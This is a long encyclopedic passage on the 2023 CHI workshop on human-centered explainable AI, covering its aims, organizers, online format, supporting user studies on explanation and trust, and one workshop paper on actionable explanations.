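# The 2023 workshop on Human-Centered Explainable AI at CHI: "Coming of Age"

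## What is human-centered explainable AI, and how far had it come by 2023?

The third workshop on Human-Centered Explainable AI was part of CHI 2023, the Association for Computing Machinery's annual Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems and the main conference on human-computer interaction. CHI met in Hamburg, but the organizers planned the workshop to be held online. Upol Ehsan, then a doctoral candidate at Georgia Tech, proposed it with eight co-organizers. In their proposal, *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, subtitled "Coming of Age", they claimed a "maturation" through the 2021 and 2022 workshops and wanted the field to move from describing its problems to acting on them.

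### The black box and the person in front of it

Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods that give people understandable information about how an AI system behaves or why it produced an output. Demand for these methods arose because some AI models are black boxes, meaning that their users cannot see or follow their inner workings. Deep neural networks are the standard example, since even experts struggle to understand them. Hospitals, banks and courts still use AI systems, and the people affected may want to contest a result. Ehsan, Mara and colleagues' proposal for the first workshop, *Operationalizing Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable AI*, cites a European expert group's view that anyone whose life an AI system significantly affects should be able to demand a suitable explanation.

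Engineers have two broad ways to meet the demand. They can build a model simple enough to read directly, such as a small decision tree, or they can keep an opaque model and generate an explanation afterward, which researchers call post-hoc explanation. A post-hoc method might score how far each input pushed a prediction up or down, or it might produce a sentence justifying the prediction. These explanations aim to tell somebody something useful about the model and don't have to describe exactly how it works.

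Human-centered explainable AI (HCXAI) is the view that researchers must design and judge an explanation by who receives it, why and in what setting, as well as by what it reveals of the model. Hence the organizers' slogan is that who opens the black box matters as much as how, if not more. Ehsan and Riedl (2020) named the approach in *Human-centered Explainable AI* and made "explainable to whom?" its founding question. They thought XAI researchers had come to treat explainability as a property of models, and asked whether the "ability" in the word lies in the model, in the person interpreting it, or somewhere between the two.

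The organizers' example in 2023 was an automated vehicle. Its engineers, the agencies that sell it, the policymakers who regulate it and the people who drive it all need different explanations. The organizers do not say how these would differ, but an engineer asking why the car braked, for example, may want sensor readings and internal scores, whereas a driver may have only a few seconds to decide whether to take the wheel.

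Ehsan and Riedl reached their position partly through work with a video game. Their team trained an AI agent to play *Frogger*, in which a frog has to cross a road and a river, and separately trained a neural network to translate each situation and move into a remark a human player might have made. They collected 225 pairs of actions and explanations from 12 players in the first round, and more than 2,000 from 60 players in the second. In the second round they built two versions of the explainer. One took as input only the 7-by-7 patch around the frog that the agent used. The other took the whole screen, and the team expected it to give fuller explanations. Viewers noticed the difference in style and preferred the detailed explanations where the context allowed.

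That preference is awkward because the whole-screen explainer could mention things that had played no part in the agent's decision. Ehsan and Riedl acknowledge that their method gives up an accurate view of the decision process in exchange for a real-time response in ordinary language. An explanation can therefore suit its audience well and still misdescribe the machine, which is relevant to much of the later discussion of trust.

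Partly for this reason, they did not want user acceptance to be the only goal. They describe a hospital where an AI system sets the order in which radiologists read their cases, and a bad ordering can leave an emergency trauma patient waiting. Should the explanation nudge the radiologist to accept the order, or provoke some reasonable skepticism about it? They leave open how to evaluate an explanation meant to provoke skepticism.

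They also extend the idea to the setting in which people use AI. HCXAI researchers call AI systems sociotechnical, meaning that one has to consider the technology together with the people, organizations and rules around it. Suppose an AI system recommends how much cloud computing capacity a company should buy, and supports this with data on past usage. The engineer who approves the purchase will answer to colleagues if the service crashes or the money is wasted. Ehsan and Riedl suggest that someone in this position may need to know what the rest of the team thinks of the recommendation, which an explanation of the model's internals can't provide.

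### Why the organizers expected no single definition

To tie this together, the organizers drew on the Social Construction of Technology (SCOT), a theory from the sociology of technology that treats a technology's shape and function as the outcome of human action. Pinch and Bijker laid out its main terms in 1984 in *The social construction of facts and artefacts*, using the history of the bicycle as a case. A "relevant social group" is a set of people who give an artifact the same meaning. For the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and "anti-cyclists". "Interpretive flexibility" means that one artifact can have several such meanings at once. An athlete could see the high-wheeled bicycle as a test of nerve, for example, while someone else saw it as a menace.

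In this theory, a design settles because the relevant groups accept that it works for them, not because it works in some objective sense. *The Social Construction of Technology* describes this as "closure".

The organizers treat explainability the way the social construction of technology (SCOT) treats the bicycle. The relevant groups are machine-learning researchers, policymakers, practitioners and end users, who use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably or in conflicting senses. In 2021 Ehsan and colleagues wrote that XAI had no agreed definition and was "far from a closure" of interpretations or methods. If SCOT is right, more careful wording will not resolve these differences, because each group has a use for its own meaning. Researchers can still specify which meaning applies in which setting and use it to develop something practical, such as a design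 guideline, an evaluation method or an accountability rule. The organizers call this "operationalizing" and insist that it need not force one definition on everybody.

They were right that the definitions would not converge soon. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) gathers definitions from the literature that still differ. In one, AI systems explain their own output; in another, XAI is a set of methods for revealing how decisions are made; in a third, it is a research field that tries to make results easier to understand.

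However, if each group may keep its own meaning, a result obtained with one group may not hold for another. The organizers still asked for "transferable evaluation methods" in all three years. They knew of the tension, since each proposal also asks about the pitfalls of standardized metrics. In 2021 they listed quantities that AI researchers compute, such as an explanation's fidelity to the model or its compactness, alongside measures taken from people, including an eight-item scale of satisfaction with an explanation. An explanation may score well on fidelity without helping the person reading it.

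### Two studies behind the argument

The organizers could support the claim that it matters who receives an explanation with an experiment from their own circle. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues posted a first version, *The Who in Explainable AI*, in July 2021. The final version, *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), came out a year after the 2023 workshop. It compares 96 students from a university AI course with 83 people who had no background in AI or programming and were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

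All participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to bring food to stranded space explorers. The robots ran the same algorithm and made identical moves, but their commentary differed. One explained its reasons in plain English, one only announced its move ("I will move right"), and one displayed only numbers. These numbers were Q-values, which estimate how much future reward each available action would bring. The robot picks the action with the highest value. The researchers did not tell participants what the numbers meant or which action each number belonged to. Participants then ranked the robots on understandability, intelligence, friendliness, their confidence in each robot, and their willingness to give it a second chance after a failure.

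Overall, the robot that gave reasons ranked highest. Its odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times those of the announcing robot, whose odds were 2.66 times those of the numerical robot. The two groups differed on the two less popular robots. People without AI training had about twice the students' odds of ranking the announcing robot higher, while the students had 2.15 times the other group's odds of ranking the numerical robot higher.

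Oddly, the students found the announcing robot easier to understand than the numerical one but rated the numerical one as more intelligent. In their written answers, they took the numbers as evidence of an algorithm at work and supposed that they could use them for debugging, often while admitting that they could not make sense of them. Some participants without AI training also thought the numerical robot was intelligent, but because they found its numbers incomprehensible. One wrote of its output that "because I could not understand" it, "I deemed it to be intelligent".

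This is good evidence that two audiences can read the same explanation differently, but weaker evidence that AI training causes the difference. Ehsan and colleagues could not randomly assign AI training, and they concede that the groups, though similar in age and level of education, may have differed in familiarity with technology, among other things. Participants also ranked the robots without having to act on anything the robots told them. Other work has linked gender and educational background to people's trust and to the explanations they prefer, but *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) still describes the understanding of such links as limited.

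The organizers also made a harsher claim, that research on how people actually interact with explanations had found popular XAI techniques ineffective. They were almost certainly citing *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), because the 2023 proposal uses the same reference number when it mentions AI-assisted decision tools, and the two earlier proposals cite this study at that point. The study is about trust calibration, which means relying on a model when it is likely to be right and doubting it when it is likely to be wrong, rather than trusting it more overall.

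In the first experiment, 72 people on Mechanical Turk used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each made 40 predictions, saw some information from an AI model and then chose between their own answer and the model's, gaining 5 cents for a correct final answer and losing 2 for a wrong one. Some of them saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it would be right about similar people. This affected trust as intended, with participants deferring to the model more when its confidence was above 80%, but their final accuracy did not improve. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them, so when they had reason to doubt the model, their own answers were no better.

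In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested explanations by replacing the confidence score with a bar chart based on Shapley values, a popular technique that splits a single prediction into contributions from each attribute, such as age, occupation or marital status. The chart made no detectable difference. People who saw it deferred to the model about as often as those who saw neither chart nor confidence score, whether the model's confidence was high or low, and their accuracy did not rise. They could have added up the bars for and against a high income and seen from a near tie that the model's confidence was low, but the researchers suspected that they instead looked at the longest bars and checked whether they seemed sensible. Being married is a plausible reason to predict a high income, and it would appear in both confident and unconfident predictions.

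Only nine people took part in that second experiment, and they were compared with two groups of nine from the first, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Zhang and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the chart design may explain the result. The study also tested only one technique, one chart design and one task, with laypeople standing in for experts, so it is limited evidence for a claim about "popular XAI techniques".

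That result has some support from a larger experiment, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020). Participants with AI help were slightly more confident in their decisions than participants without it, and adding an explanation produced no further gain. In an earlier study by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, explanations did improve people's decisions. But their model was right 87% of the time and unaided people only 51%, so anything that made people defer to the model would have helped. Zhang and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the explanations made people more likely to accept the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

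### The workshops of 2021 and 2022

The first workshop, held online in May 2021, drew more than 100 people from over 14 countries, according to the following year's proposal, *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, by Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues. The organizers had planned for about 30 participants and at most 40. They accepted 24 of more than 50 submissions. Tim Miller gave the keynote. The proposal cites his work on explanation and the social sciences for the jibe that XAI was a case of "inmates running the asylum", with developers designing explanations for people like themselves. The paper sessions covered the involvement of end users, the design of explanations and theoretical frameworks. Participants debated how to evaluate XAI systems and what "human-centered" means in different contexts, and also discussed design guidelines for accountability.

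By the time of the 2022 proposal, the journal *ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems* had accepted a special issue on HCXAI that grew out of the 2021 meeting, and the organizers intended to invite strong papers from the second workshop for it.

In 2022, the workshop replaced the keynote lecture with a "fireside chat" with Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist known for her research on explanation. The topics had become more specific. One session covered trust and cooperation, another covered tailoring explanations to individuals, and a third, titled "Concerns and Issues", covered dark patterns, which are designs that steer users against their own interest. In explainable AI, a dark pattern might be an explanation that induces unwarranted reliance on a system. There is some experimental support for this concern. Ehsan and colleagues cite work in which even placebo explanations, which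 contain no justification, led people to trust an AI system. They also distinguish dark patterns, which are intended to deceive, from "explainability pitfalls", in which a well-meant explanation misleads. Their own participants' trust in unlabelled numbers was one such pitfall.

The 2022 organizers asked about both kinds of harm. They also added "when" to the earlier questions of who, why and where, citing a study in which physicians' receptivity to a model's output changed with their stress and fatigue.

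### How much maturity the record supports

In 2023 the organizers reported that the 2021 and 2022 workshops had together drawn over 220 participants from over 18 countries and over 110 submissions. Subtracting the 2021 figures leaves roughly 120 participants and 60 submissions for 2022, about a fifth more than the year before. Someone who attended both workshops may be counted twice.

These are respectable numbers for a workshop that began with hopes of 30 people. They show steady demand and international participation, which the organizers credit partly to the online format because it spared participants travel costs and visas. Together with the journal issue, they are fair evidence that a community existed. But the submissions were position papers, short pieces that argue a view for discussion, so their number cannot show whether any proposed method worked, whether a company adopted it,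 or whether anybody made a better decision because of it.

The guiding questions in the workshop proposals became sharper over time. In 2021, Ehsan and colleagues asked who the stakeholders of XAI were and what they needed. In 2022, they asked how to stop people from weaponizing explanations, and in 2023 the question was how to design systems that resist such use. The organizers understood the problems better, but the list of intended outputs hardly changed. Frameworks, transferable evaluation methods and design guidelines appear in the 2021 proposal, whose title already begins with "Operationalizing". They appear again in 2022 and in 2023, when the organizers added principles for accountability. This repetition suggests that the first two workshops had not fully delivered the original three.

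Some of the evidence also came from the workshop's own organizers. Q. Vera Liao, a co-organizer in 2021 and 2022, co-wrote both the robot study and the income study, and Ehsan and Riedl co-wrote the robot study with her. This does not make the findings wrong, but a mature field would normally have outsiders repeating its central experiments with larger samples, and the organizers cited no such replication of either study. The field was also unsettled by the standard of the theory the organizers had borrowed. In 2023 they still wrote, in nearly the same words as two years before, that its communities used basic terms interchangeably.

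## What did the 2023 workshop set out to do, and how was it organized?

The organizers used "coming of age" to mean a turn from description to action, which involved working out the "so what?" of the first two workshops' findings. For example, researchers had shown that groups of users have distinct goals, so the next step was to design explanations that support those goals. The organizers also applied the phrase to the community itself, which they thought might one day run its own conference.

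### Four products and three levels

Ehsan and colleagues wanted analysis frameworks, design guidelines, transferable evaluation methods and principles for accountability. They did not describe what any of these would look like when finished, but automated lending, which they mention elsewhere in the proposal, can illustrate them. An analysis framework might help a bank work out who needs an explanation of a loan decision (the applicant, the loan officer, an auditor) and what each of them has to do with it. A design guideline might be to give the applicant at least one reason that he or she can act on. With a transferable evaluation method, a second bank with different customers and a different model could repeat the first bank's test of whether its explanations helped. A principle for accountability would establish who is responsible for a misleading explanation.

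The organizers wanted this work to go on at the "conceptual, methodological, and technical levels", which they also left undefined. Conceptual work presumably changes what researchers count as part of an explanation. One example is the idea of "seams", which Ehsan, Liao and colleagues applied to AI in *Seamful XAI* (2022), about five months before the workshop. A seam is a mismatch between what a system's designers expected and the conditions in which people use it. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic model trained on patients much younger than the hospital's. A standard XAI method would show the doctor which inputs drove a diagnosis but not the age gap, which may matter more. Ehsan and colleagues, who explored the idea with 43 practitioners, argue that AI systems will inevitably make mistakes, and that hiding the seams to keep the experience smooth can leave users unable to limit the damage.

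Methodological work concerns how researchers find out whether an explanation achieves its purpose. For example, Stumpf, Teso and Daly report in *Explainability in Focus* on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science meetings, where researchers worked on reusable experiment designs. Another team can keep the comparison and the measures from such a design while substituting its own AI system and participants. That seems close to what the workshop's organizers meant by a transferable method. Such a method was evidently still missing in 2025, since Stumpf and colleagues describe the challenges of evaluating XAI as "pressing".

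At the technical level, researchers build the software that produces explanations. One example is the neural network that put a *Frogger* agent's moves into ordinary words, although Ehsan and Riedl present it as an example of engineering and the understanding of human factors developing together. The levels overlap in practice, and the organizers did not assign any of their four products to a particular level.

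### The guiding questions

The organizers listed fifteen questions to prompt position papers. Eight closely resemble questions Ehsan and colleagues asked in 2022, and the other seven are new.

The first questions on the list are about power: whose "voices" AI explanations represent, and who gets to decide which explanations users see. In most cases the company that builds or buys the system decides. A lender that can choose among several true reasons for refusing a loan may show the applicant the one least likely to provoke a complaint. In 2022 the organizers had asked more vaguely how to address power dynamics to promote equity and diversity. The new wording is better because a researcher can go into a company and find out who approves the text of an explanation.

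In discussing dark patterns, the organizers worried about "over-reliance or over-adoption". They did not say what would make a system resistant, but researchers could test for it by checking whether people accept more of a model's wrong answers when they see its explanation than when they don't. Zhang and colleagues made roughly this comparison with their income predictions. The organizers also wanted explanations that people can act on, and suggested "action-oriented nudges" that would make users better collaborators with AI. But nudges also steer people, and whether a nudge is a help or a dark pattern depends on whose interest it serves. The designer may not be the best judge of that.

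Several questions concern matters that a legislator or regulator could take up, and two of these are about companies. The organizers asked how to hold the makers of XAI systems accountable to prevent ethics washing, which means professing ethical principles without changing practice. A firm might add an explanation panel to its product and advertise the product as transparent without ever checking whether anybody understands the panel. The organizers also asked about perverse incentives, such as putting growth and AI adoption above everything else. If managers judge a product team by how many people use the AI system, an explanation that makes users doubt the system will look like a failure even when the doubt is justified.

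The proposal for "XAI Impact Assessments" comes closest to a policy instrument. It is modeled on the algorithmic impact assessment, in which an organization works out whom an automated system could affect, how badly, and what it will do to reduce the harm, preferably before the system is used. Canada's federal government requires one for many of its own automated decision systems. Officials answer a questionnaire, their answers determine which of four impact levels applies, and higher levels require stricter safeguards. An XAI equivalent would presumably examine how the explanation itself could cause harm, including who will read it, what they might wrongly conclude, and whether it will make them too trusting. The organizers did not specify who would carry out such an assessment, whether the results would be public, or what would follow from a bad one.

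They were just as brief on privacy, asking whether anyone could reconcile it with XAI and, if not, why not. The two can conflict, since a bank that justifies a refusal by describing similar applicants from its records may disclose something about those applicants. None of the fifteen questions mentions a law, a regulator or a penalty, so a policymaker would have found a list of problems worth working on but little that could go into a rule. That is normal for a call for papers, which is meant to get other people to supply the detail, but it left the "action" to the people submitting papers.

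The organizers kept their question about the pitfalls of standardized evaluation metrics but dropped its 2022 companion, on how to develop transferable evaluation methods and which constructs these should measure. Such methods nevertheless remained one of the workshop's four products. The questions therefore encouraged authors to criticize common measures but not to build new ones, which is odd in a year devoted to building. The two aims can probably coexist. Stumpf and colleagues list both the need for standardized metrics and the relevance of context among their seminar's themes.

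A related question was when to trust an AI system's explanations and when to ignore them. In 2022 the organizers had mostly used "when" to mean the moment someone sees an explanation, but by 2023 they used it to mean the conditions under which an explanation deserves belief. This is arguably the harder problem, since a user who could reliably tell a good explanation from a bad one would already know a good deal about the model.

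The organizers' most open question was which issues in the Global South affect human-centered XAI and how to address them. They named no such issues. They were more specific in their suggestions for the workshop's videos, where they asked what XAI would look like if most AI development took place in the Global South, or if it drew on indigenous ways of thinking.

Two new questions about machines were whether explanations in physical systems such as self-driving cars differ from those in automated lending, and what hardware companies should consider. The list does not mention chatbots or large language models because proposals for CHI 2023's *Workshops and Symposia* were due on October 13, 2022, before ChatGPT existed publicly. OpenAI released it on November 30, the day organizers were to hear whether their proposals had been accepted.

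### Who the organizers were

The nine organizers included Ehsan and Mark Riedl, who both worked at Georgia Tech. Riedl is a professor of computing there, and his research includes explainable AI and storytelling by machines. Ehsan studied ethical issues in the Global South and explanations for people without AI training. He was also an affiliate of the Data & Society Research Institute.

Three other organizers came from driving research. Andreas Riener, a professor of human-machine interaction, ran driving-simulator labs at Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt in Germany. Carina Manger, trained in psychology and human factors, ran simulator studies of explanations in automated driving at the same institution. Philipp Wintersberger worked as a software engineer for ten years before studying trust in automation. The proposal repeats his 2022 biography, which places him in Ingolstadt as well, but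 CHI 2023 (2022) lists him at the University of Applied Sciences Upper Austria and TU Wien. This group probably influenced the organizers' choice of an automated vehicle as their main example.

The other four organizers had ties to companies. Elizabeth Anne Watkins, an organizational sociologist by training, had moved from Princeton to Intel Labs since the previous workshop and sat on Intel's Responsible AI Advisory Council. Gonzalo Ramos, at Microsoft, studied how people can teach machine-learning systems interactively. Justin Weisz led a human-AI collaboration team at IBM Research and was studying what explanations business users of generative AI need. Hal Daumé III split his time between the University of Maryland and Microsoft, and worked on language processing and its social harms. In 2022, only two of the eight organizers, Daumé and Q. Vera Liao of Microsoft, had such ties. Liao was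 not on the 2023 committee. CHI 2023 lists her as a co-organizer of a generative AI workshop scheduled for the same Friday.

The company researchers were an asset to a workshop that wanted practical results, because they may have known how product teams decide what to show users and which proposals would not fit a release schedule. They were also in an awkward position on ethics washing and perverse incentives, since their employers are among the organizations in question. That doesn't mean they softened the discussion of either topic. Both questions were already on the list in 2022, when fewer company researchers were on the committee.

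The organizers called themselves a global team that spanned public policy and sociology as well as AI. Watkins represented sociology and had also worked at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. However, all nine organizers had posts in the United States, Germany or Austria, and none worked for a regulator, a court, a hospital or a group representing people affected by AI decisions. The 2021 committee had included a legal scholar, Sandra Wachter of Oxford. The 2023 committee had nobody comparable, although it added principles for accountability to its aims. The organizers said their shortlist of speakers included people from philosophy and policy, so they may have meant to fill the gap with invited speakers.

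### Two evenings online

The organizers planned two four-hour sessions on consecutive days, tentatively from 7 to 11 p.m. in Hamburg (1 to 5 p.m. on the US East Coast). Two weeks beforehand, participants would receive reading material and start introducing themselves on Discord, a chat platform where the community had kept a server since 2021. They would watch the talks on Zoom and discuss them on Discord, so that discussion could continue after each talk ended.

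The first day was to begin with a fireside chat, in which an invited guest would present for 15 minutes and then take questions for 45. Talks on the accepted papers would follow, about a third of them full presentations and the rest rapid poster talks. If 24 papers were accepted, as in 2021, there would be about eight full talks and sixteen short ones. In the call for papers, Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues asked for "justifiable arguments" of up to four pages, excluding references, down from six the year before.

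The 2023 workshop added a track for provocative videos of 60 to 90 seconds, called "The Sanities & Insanities of XAI". The organizers suggested public service announcements from the future, or a poetry reading about a dystopia. They hoped to attract artists, activists and policymakers, who have useful views but seldom write academic papers. Video was a sensible choice, since having to write a four-page paper in a conference template is a real obstacle for a city official, for example. But the organizers wanted the videos to inspire discussion about the unknowns of XAI, which is a less concrete result than a design guideline.

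The second day was to open with an expert panel, followed by breakout groups of up to six people on topics that participants had proposed in a survey. Each group would then have two minutes to report. If all of the expected 100 to 125 participants had joined groups of six, the resulting 17 to 21 groups would have needed 34 to 42 minutes for their reports. The 2022 timetable had allowed 25 minutes for reports and 90 for group work.

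Six people can find an idea worth pursuing in an hour and a half, and the organizers credit earlier breakout sessions with many collaborations and papers, but that is too little time to write a guideline and try it out on anyone. The exercises they describe also involve imagining things, such as "papers from the future" or news headlines about XAI. In 2022, Ehsan and colleagues had also mentioned having groups draft experimental designs or frameworks on a shared whiteboard. That exercise suits the 2023 theme better than any other they proposed in either year, but they left it out of the 2023 plan. Apart from the videos, the format was nearly the same as the year before, so the move to action was mostly a change in what the organizers asked people to write and talk about.

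The organizers planned for a workshop about the same size as the two earlier ones. They expected 100 to 125 participants, the same number they had forecast for 2022, and 50 to 60 submissions.

### Why they stayed online

The workshop was fully virtual, although most of CHI had returned to meeting in person. Of the 41 workshops that CHI 2023 listed, 12 were on-site only, 26 were hybrid and three were fully virtual. The organizers' main reason was fairness. They said that savings on travel and visas had brought strong attendance from the Global South in both previous years. They also cited continuing problems with COVID and unequal access to vaccines, and were concerned that the workshop rooms in Hamburg might be too small for the group.

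The organizers also wrote that CHI would clash with Ramadan and Eid for the third year in a row. An online workshop needs no room at the venue, so it can take place outside the conference dates. In 2022 the organizers had used this flexibility to wait until the holidays were over.

Some barriers to attendance remained online. Participants still had to pay the conference fee, since at least one author of each accepted paper had to register for a day of CHI and the Discord server would admit only people who had registered. The proposed hours suited Europe, Africa and the Americas, but in India they ran from 10:30 p.m. to 2:30 a.m. The organizers said that earlier participants had preferred this slot, and promised to settle the final time collectively. They planned to accept prerecorded talks and archive the sessions for anyone who could not attend live. They also reported "zero cases" in which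 technical trouble had kept a participant from attending fully, though this count would miss people whose connection was too poor for them to sign up at all.

Online conferences mainly lose the unplanned encounters, such as a conversation over coffee that turns into a project. The organizers conceded that it is hard to build rapport quickly online, and they tried to help with early introductions on Discord and a virtual happy hour with scavenger hunts around participants' homes. That difficulty was a real drawback for a community that hoped to write guidelines together, because such work depends on people knowing and trusting each other. But a meeting in Hamburg would have left out some of the people whose absence from XAI the organizers were complaining about, so on balance the choice to meet online looks right.

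### The record of the event

CHI 2023 scheduled the workshop for Friday, April 28, the last day of the conference, and Saturday, April 29, about a week after Eid al-Fitr. These dates come from a December 2022 list, which carries a warning that details might change. The proposal came out on April 19, 2023, nine days before the scheduled start, but the organizers had written it for the October deadline, and it describes only what they planned.

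The workshop took place, since Ehsan and colleagues count it among "the previous three installments" in their proposal for the 2024 workshop. Social media posts tagged #HCXAI and #CHI2023 show some of the discussion. In one, the writer presents seams as a new idea from the workshop. In another, the writer asks whether we hold AI systems to a higher standard than people, whose accounts of their own behavior often differ from what caused it. The final timetable, the names of the fireside guest and the panelists, the attendance and the conclusions of the breakout groups remain unconfirmed.

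## What did the workshop's papers argue?

Three papers are identified as workshop papers, either in their own text or on an author's website. If the organizers accepted about as many papers as in 2021, these three are about an eighth of the total. An organizer also co-wrote one of them, so they can't establish what a typical submission was like. The three respond to the call for usable products in quite different ways. One presents a framework that connects explanations to actions, another studies how radiologists explain x-rays to each other, and the third is a feminist critique of XAI with advice for designers.

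### Connecting explanations to actions

Most work on XAI assumes that explanations change what people know and that people can then act on that knowledge. In *Why Don't You Do Something About It?* (2023), Gennie Mansi and workshop co-organizer Mark Riedl point out that researchers seldom check the second assumption. Researchers organize and evaluate explanations mostly by technical properties, which reveal little about actionability, or how far an explanation enables its recipient to act on it. Mansi and Riedl therefore set out to list the kinds of information an explanation can contain and what people could do with each.

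They reviewed existing literature, excluding papers that catalog technical methods rather than the information in explanations. They chose 30 survey papers for closer reading based on their abstracts and kept the 11 that met their criteria. They started with categories from guidance by Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute. Whenever a paper described a kind of information that did not fit, they redefined the categories and sorted everything again.

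Mansi and Riedl ended up with ten categories under three themes. "Model exposure" concerns how the model relates to its decision. "Model accountability" concerns how people created and checked the model and what its use implies. "Model context" concerns how the model fits with outside information and with its assumptions about users' circumstances. The table sorts the categories by these definitions and applies them to a home loan. The three context examples are Mansi and Riedl's, and the others illustrate what the category names suggest.

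| Theme | Category | What an applicant might learn | Surveys covering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Individual-centered | Which of her own details counted against her | Almost all |
| Exposure | Modus operandi | How the model turns an application into a decision | Almost all |
| Exposure | Comparison | How her application differs from a successful one | Almost all |
| Accountability | Model fairness | Whether the model refuses some groups more often | Almost all |
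| Accountability | Model performance | How often the model is right | About half |
| Accountability | Model implications | What else may follow if she takes the system's advice | Two at most |
| Accountability | Model responsibility | Who built the model and who answers for it | Two at most |
| Context | Model input environment | Privacy laws limited the data to the Southwest | About half |
| Context | Externally produced knowledge | The average interest rates banks charge on home loans | Two at most |
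| Context | Usage assumptions | The model learned from 10,000 applications in the Southeast and may not suit other regions | Two at most |

The coverage figures are approximate, since Mansi and Riedl give "almost every paper" as 12 although they list only 11.

They then matched each category with actions from three classes. A mental state action is a change in what someone understands or believes about the system. An XAI interaction is something the person does with the explanation's interface, such as clicking for more detail. An external action happens outside the system, such as asking another person for help or giving up on the system.

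The last row of the table shows how this works. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant in Oregon, and she learns from the explanation that the model was trained on applications from the Southeast. She can now suspect that it misjudges her local market (a mental state action), ask the system whether it used any data from Oregon (an interaction), and contest the refusal with a loan officer or try a bank that knows the area (external actions). A more typical explanation, that her debts are too high for her income, would mainly prompt her to pay off her debts, without giving her a reason to question the model's judgment.

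This makes the gaps in the literature more serious than they first look. The four categories that at most two surveys covered include who is responsible for the model and what assumptions about users are built into it. People need this information to challenge a decision.

Mansi and Riedl also found the range of visible actions "surprisingly limited", with only seven distinct interactions and six distinct external actions across all ten categories. Their list includes requesting more information or a different presentation, entering other data, requesting an audit, reporting a bias and contesting the decision. But the counts come from 11 surveys whose writers may not have been thinking about what users do, so they are weak evidence about what users could do or would want to do. Mansi and Riedl call the framework a starting point.

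The framework has two other difficulties. It lists what a person might do with a piece of information but not whether the institution will let her do it, and a right to contest a decision helps little if nobody at the bank reads the complaint. Mansi and Riedl also propose judging explanations by how much they increase users' "action potential", which measures the options people have but not whether they choose well among them. This matters because people in the income study by Zhang and colleagues used the model's confidence sensibly and still made no better decisions.

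### Asking doctors and teachers

In January 2026, Mansi and Riedl returned to the subject with Julia Kim in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*. They built a new catalog from interviews and kept the three classes of action, but they did not test or cite the 2023 framework.

The researchers interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers online, for 72 minutes on average. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dosage, with an AI system's recommendation, for a patient whom other doctors were also treating. The teachers imagined placing students in computer science courses of different levels. The researchers showed participants a non-clickable mock-up of the software and asked what they would do with each part of it and what they expected to happen. Two of the researchers then sorted 737 quotations by the information the participant wanted and the action it would support.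 Their agreement on a sample of 160 quotations was high for this sort of work, at 83.5% by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance.

The resulting catalog has 12 categories of information and 60 actions: 13 interactions, 17 external actions and 30 mental state actions. It lists about twice as many interactions as the surveys had found and nearly three times as many external actions, but the counts are not directly comparable because the definitions changed. Participants did not distinguish the model from its explanation or from the surrounding software, so Mansi and colleagues counted any use of the system as an interaction, including sending a message to a colleague. The comparison still suggests that the surveys had missed many actions, especially ways people use an explanation to deal with other people. For instance, doctors wanted to consult a pharmacist or inform a patient's family,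 and teachers wanted to talk to a counselor.

Participants mentioned "cross references" more often than any other kind of information. This is the catalog's term for material from sources they already trusted, such as medical guidelines, research papers or state teaching standards. It is close to one of the 2023 gaps, "externally produced knowledge", which almost none of the surveys had covered. So researchers had apparently neglected what users wanted most. But the mock-up had a search bar for such sources, and many participants relied on it heavily, so the study's design probably inflated the result.

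The interviews also show why technically correct information can be useless. A teacher who learned that the model was 95% accurate supposed that this was good, but wanted to know what happened to the other 5% and whether those students could get the error corrected. Participants also cared about how quickly they could get help. One teacher said she would lose faith in a system that took a semester to fix a mistake, because she needed to place her students now, and one doctor thought 20 minutes was about the right wait for an answer to a medical question.

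The catalog's treatment of mental states is its most debatable part. The researchers counted 2,190 mental state actions, 200 interactions and 270 external actions, so about 82% of the actions were mental. Mansi and colleagues take this as evidence that mental state actions are a critical part of actionability. They have a point, since a doctor who realizes that a recommendation ignores a patient's allergy has gained something important even before she changes the prescription. But the interviewers asked people to think aloud about a picture, which naturally produces more mental state actions than other kinds.

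The broad definition also lets too many explanations count as actionable. When asked how they would use information about the model's variables, one doctor answered, "I think I would trust the application more." The catalog counts such feelings as actions, but dark patterns also aim to increase trust. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reported an experiment with an AI assistant that taught people chess, and found that most explanations raise users' satisfaction whether or not they are good or even correct. Like Mansi, it recommended concentrating on actionable explanations, which only helps if "actionable" means more than making users feel better about the system.

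Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, suggest treating an explanation as a lesson and borrowing assessments from education, which could test mental state actions more strictly. (It is a position paper for CHI 2023 but does not name this workshop.) An evaluator could ask a doctor to predict when the model will fail, instead of asking whether she feels she understands it. They also note that explanations that help people learn do not always satisfy them, so an explanation may score well on one measure and poorly on the other.

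Mansi and colleagues describe their study as formative, and a sample of 14 people from two professions cannot establish how common any of these needs are. To illustrate how developers might use the catalog, they give the example of a system that helps welfare workers decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The developers would write down that they expect a risk score to change workers' decisions, and then check whether it does. If the workers mostly want to discuss the case with a colleague, the developers should redesign the system to support that. The procedure is sensible, but the researchers did not try it with welfare workers.

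### How radiologists explain an x-ray

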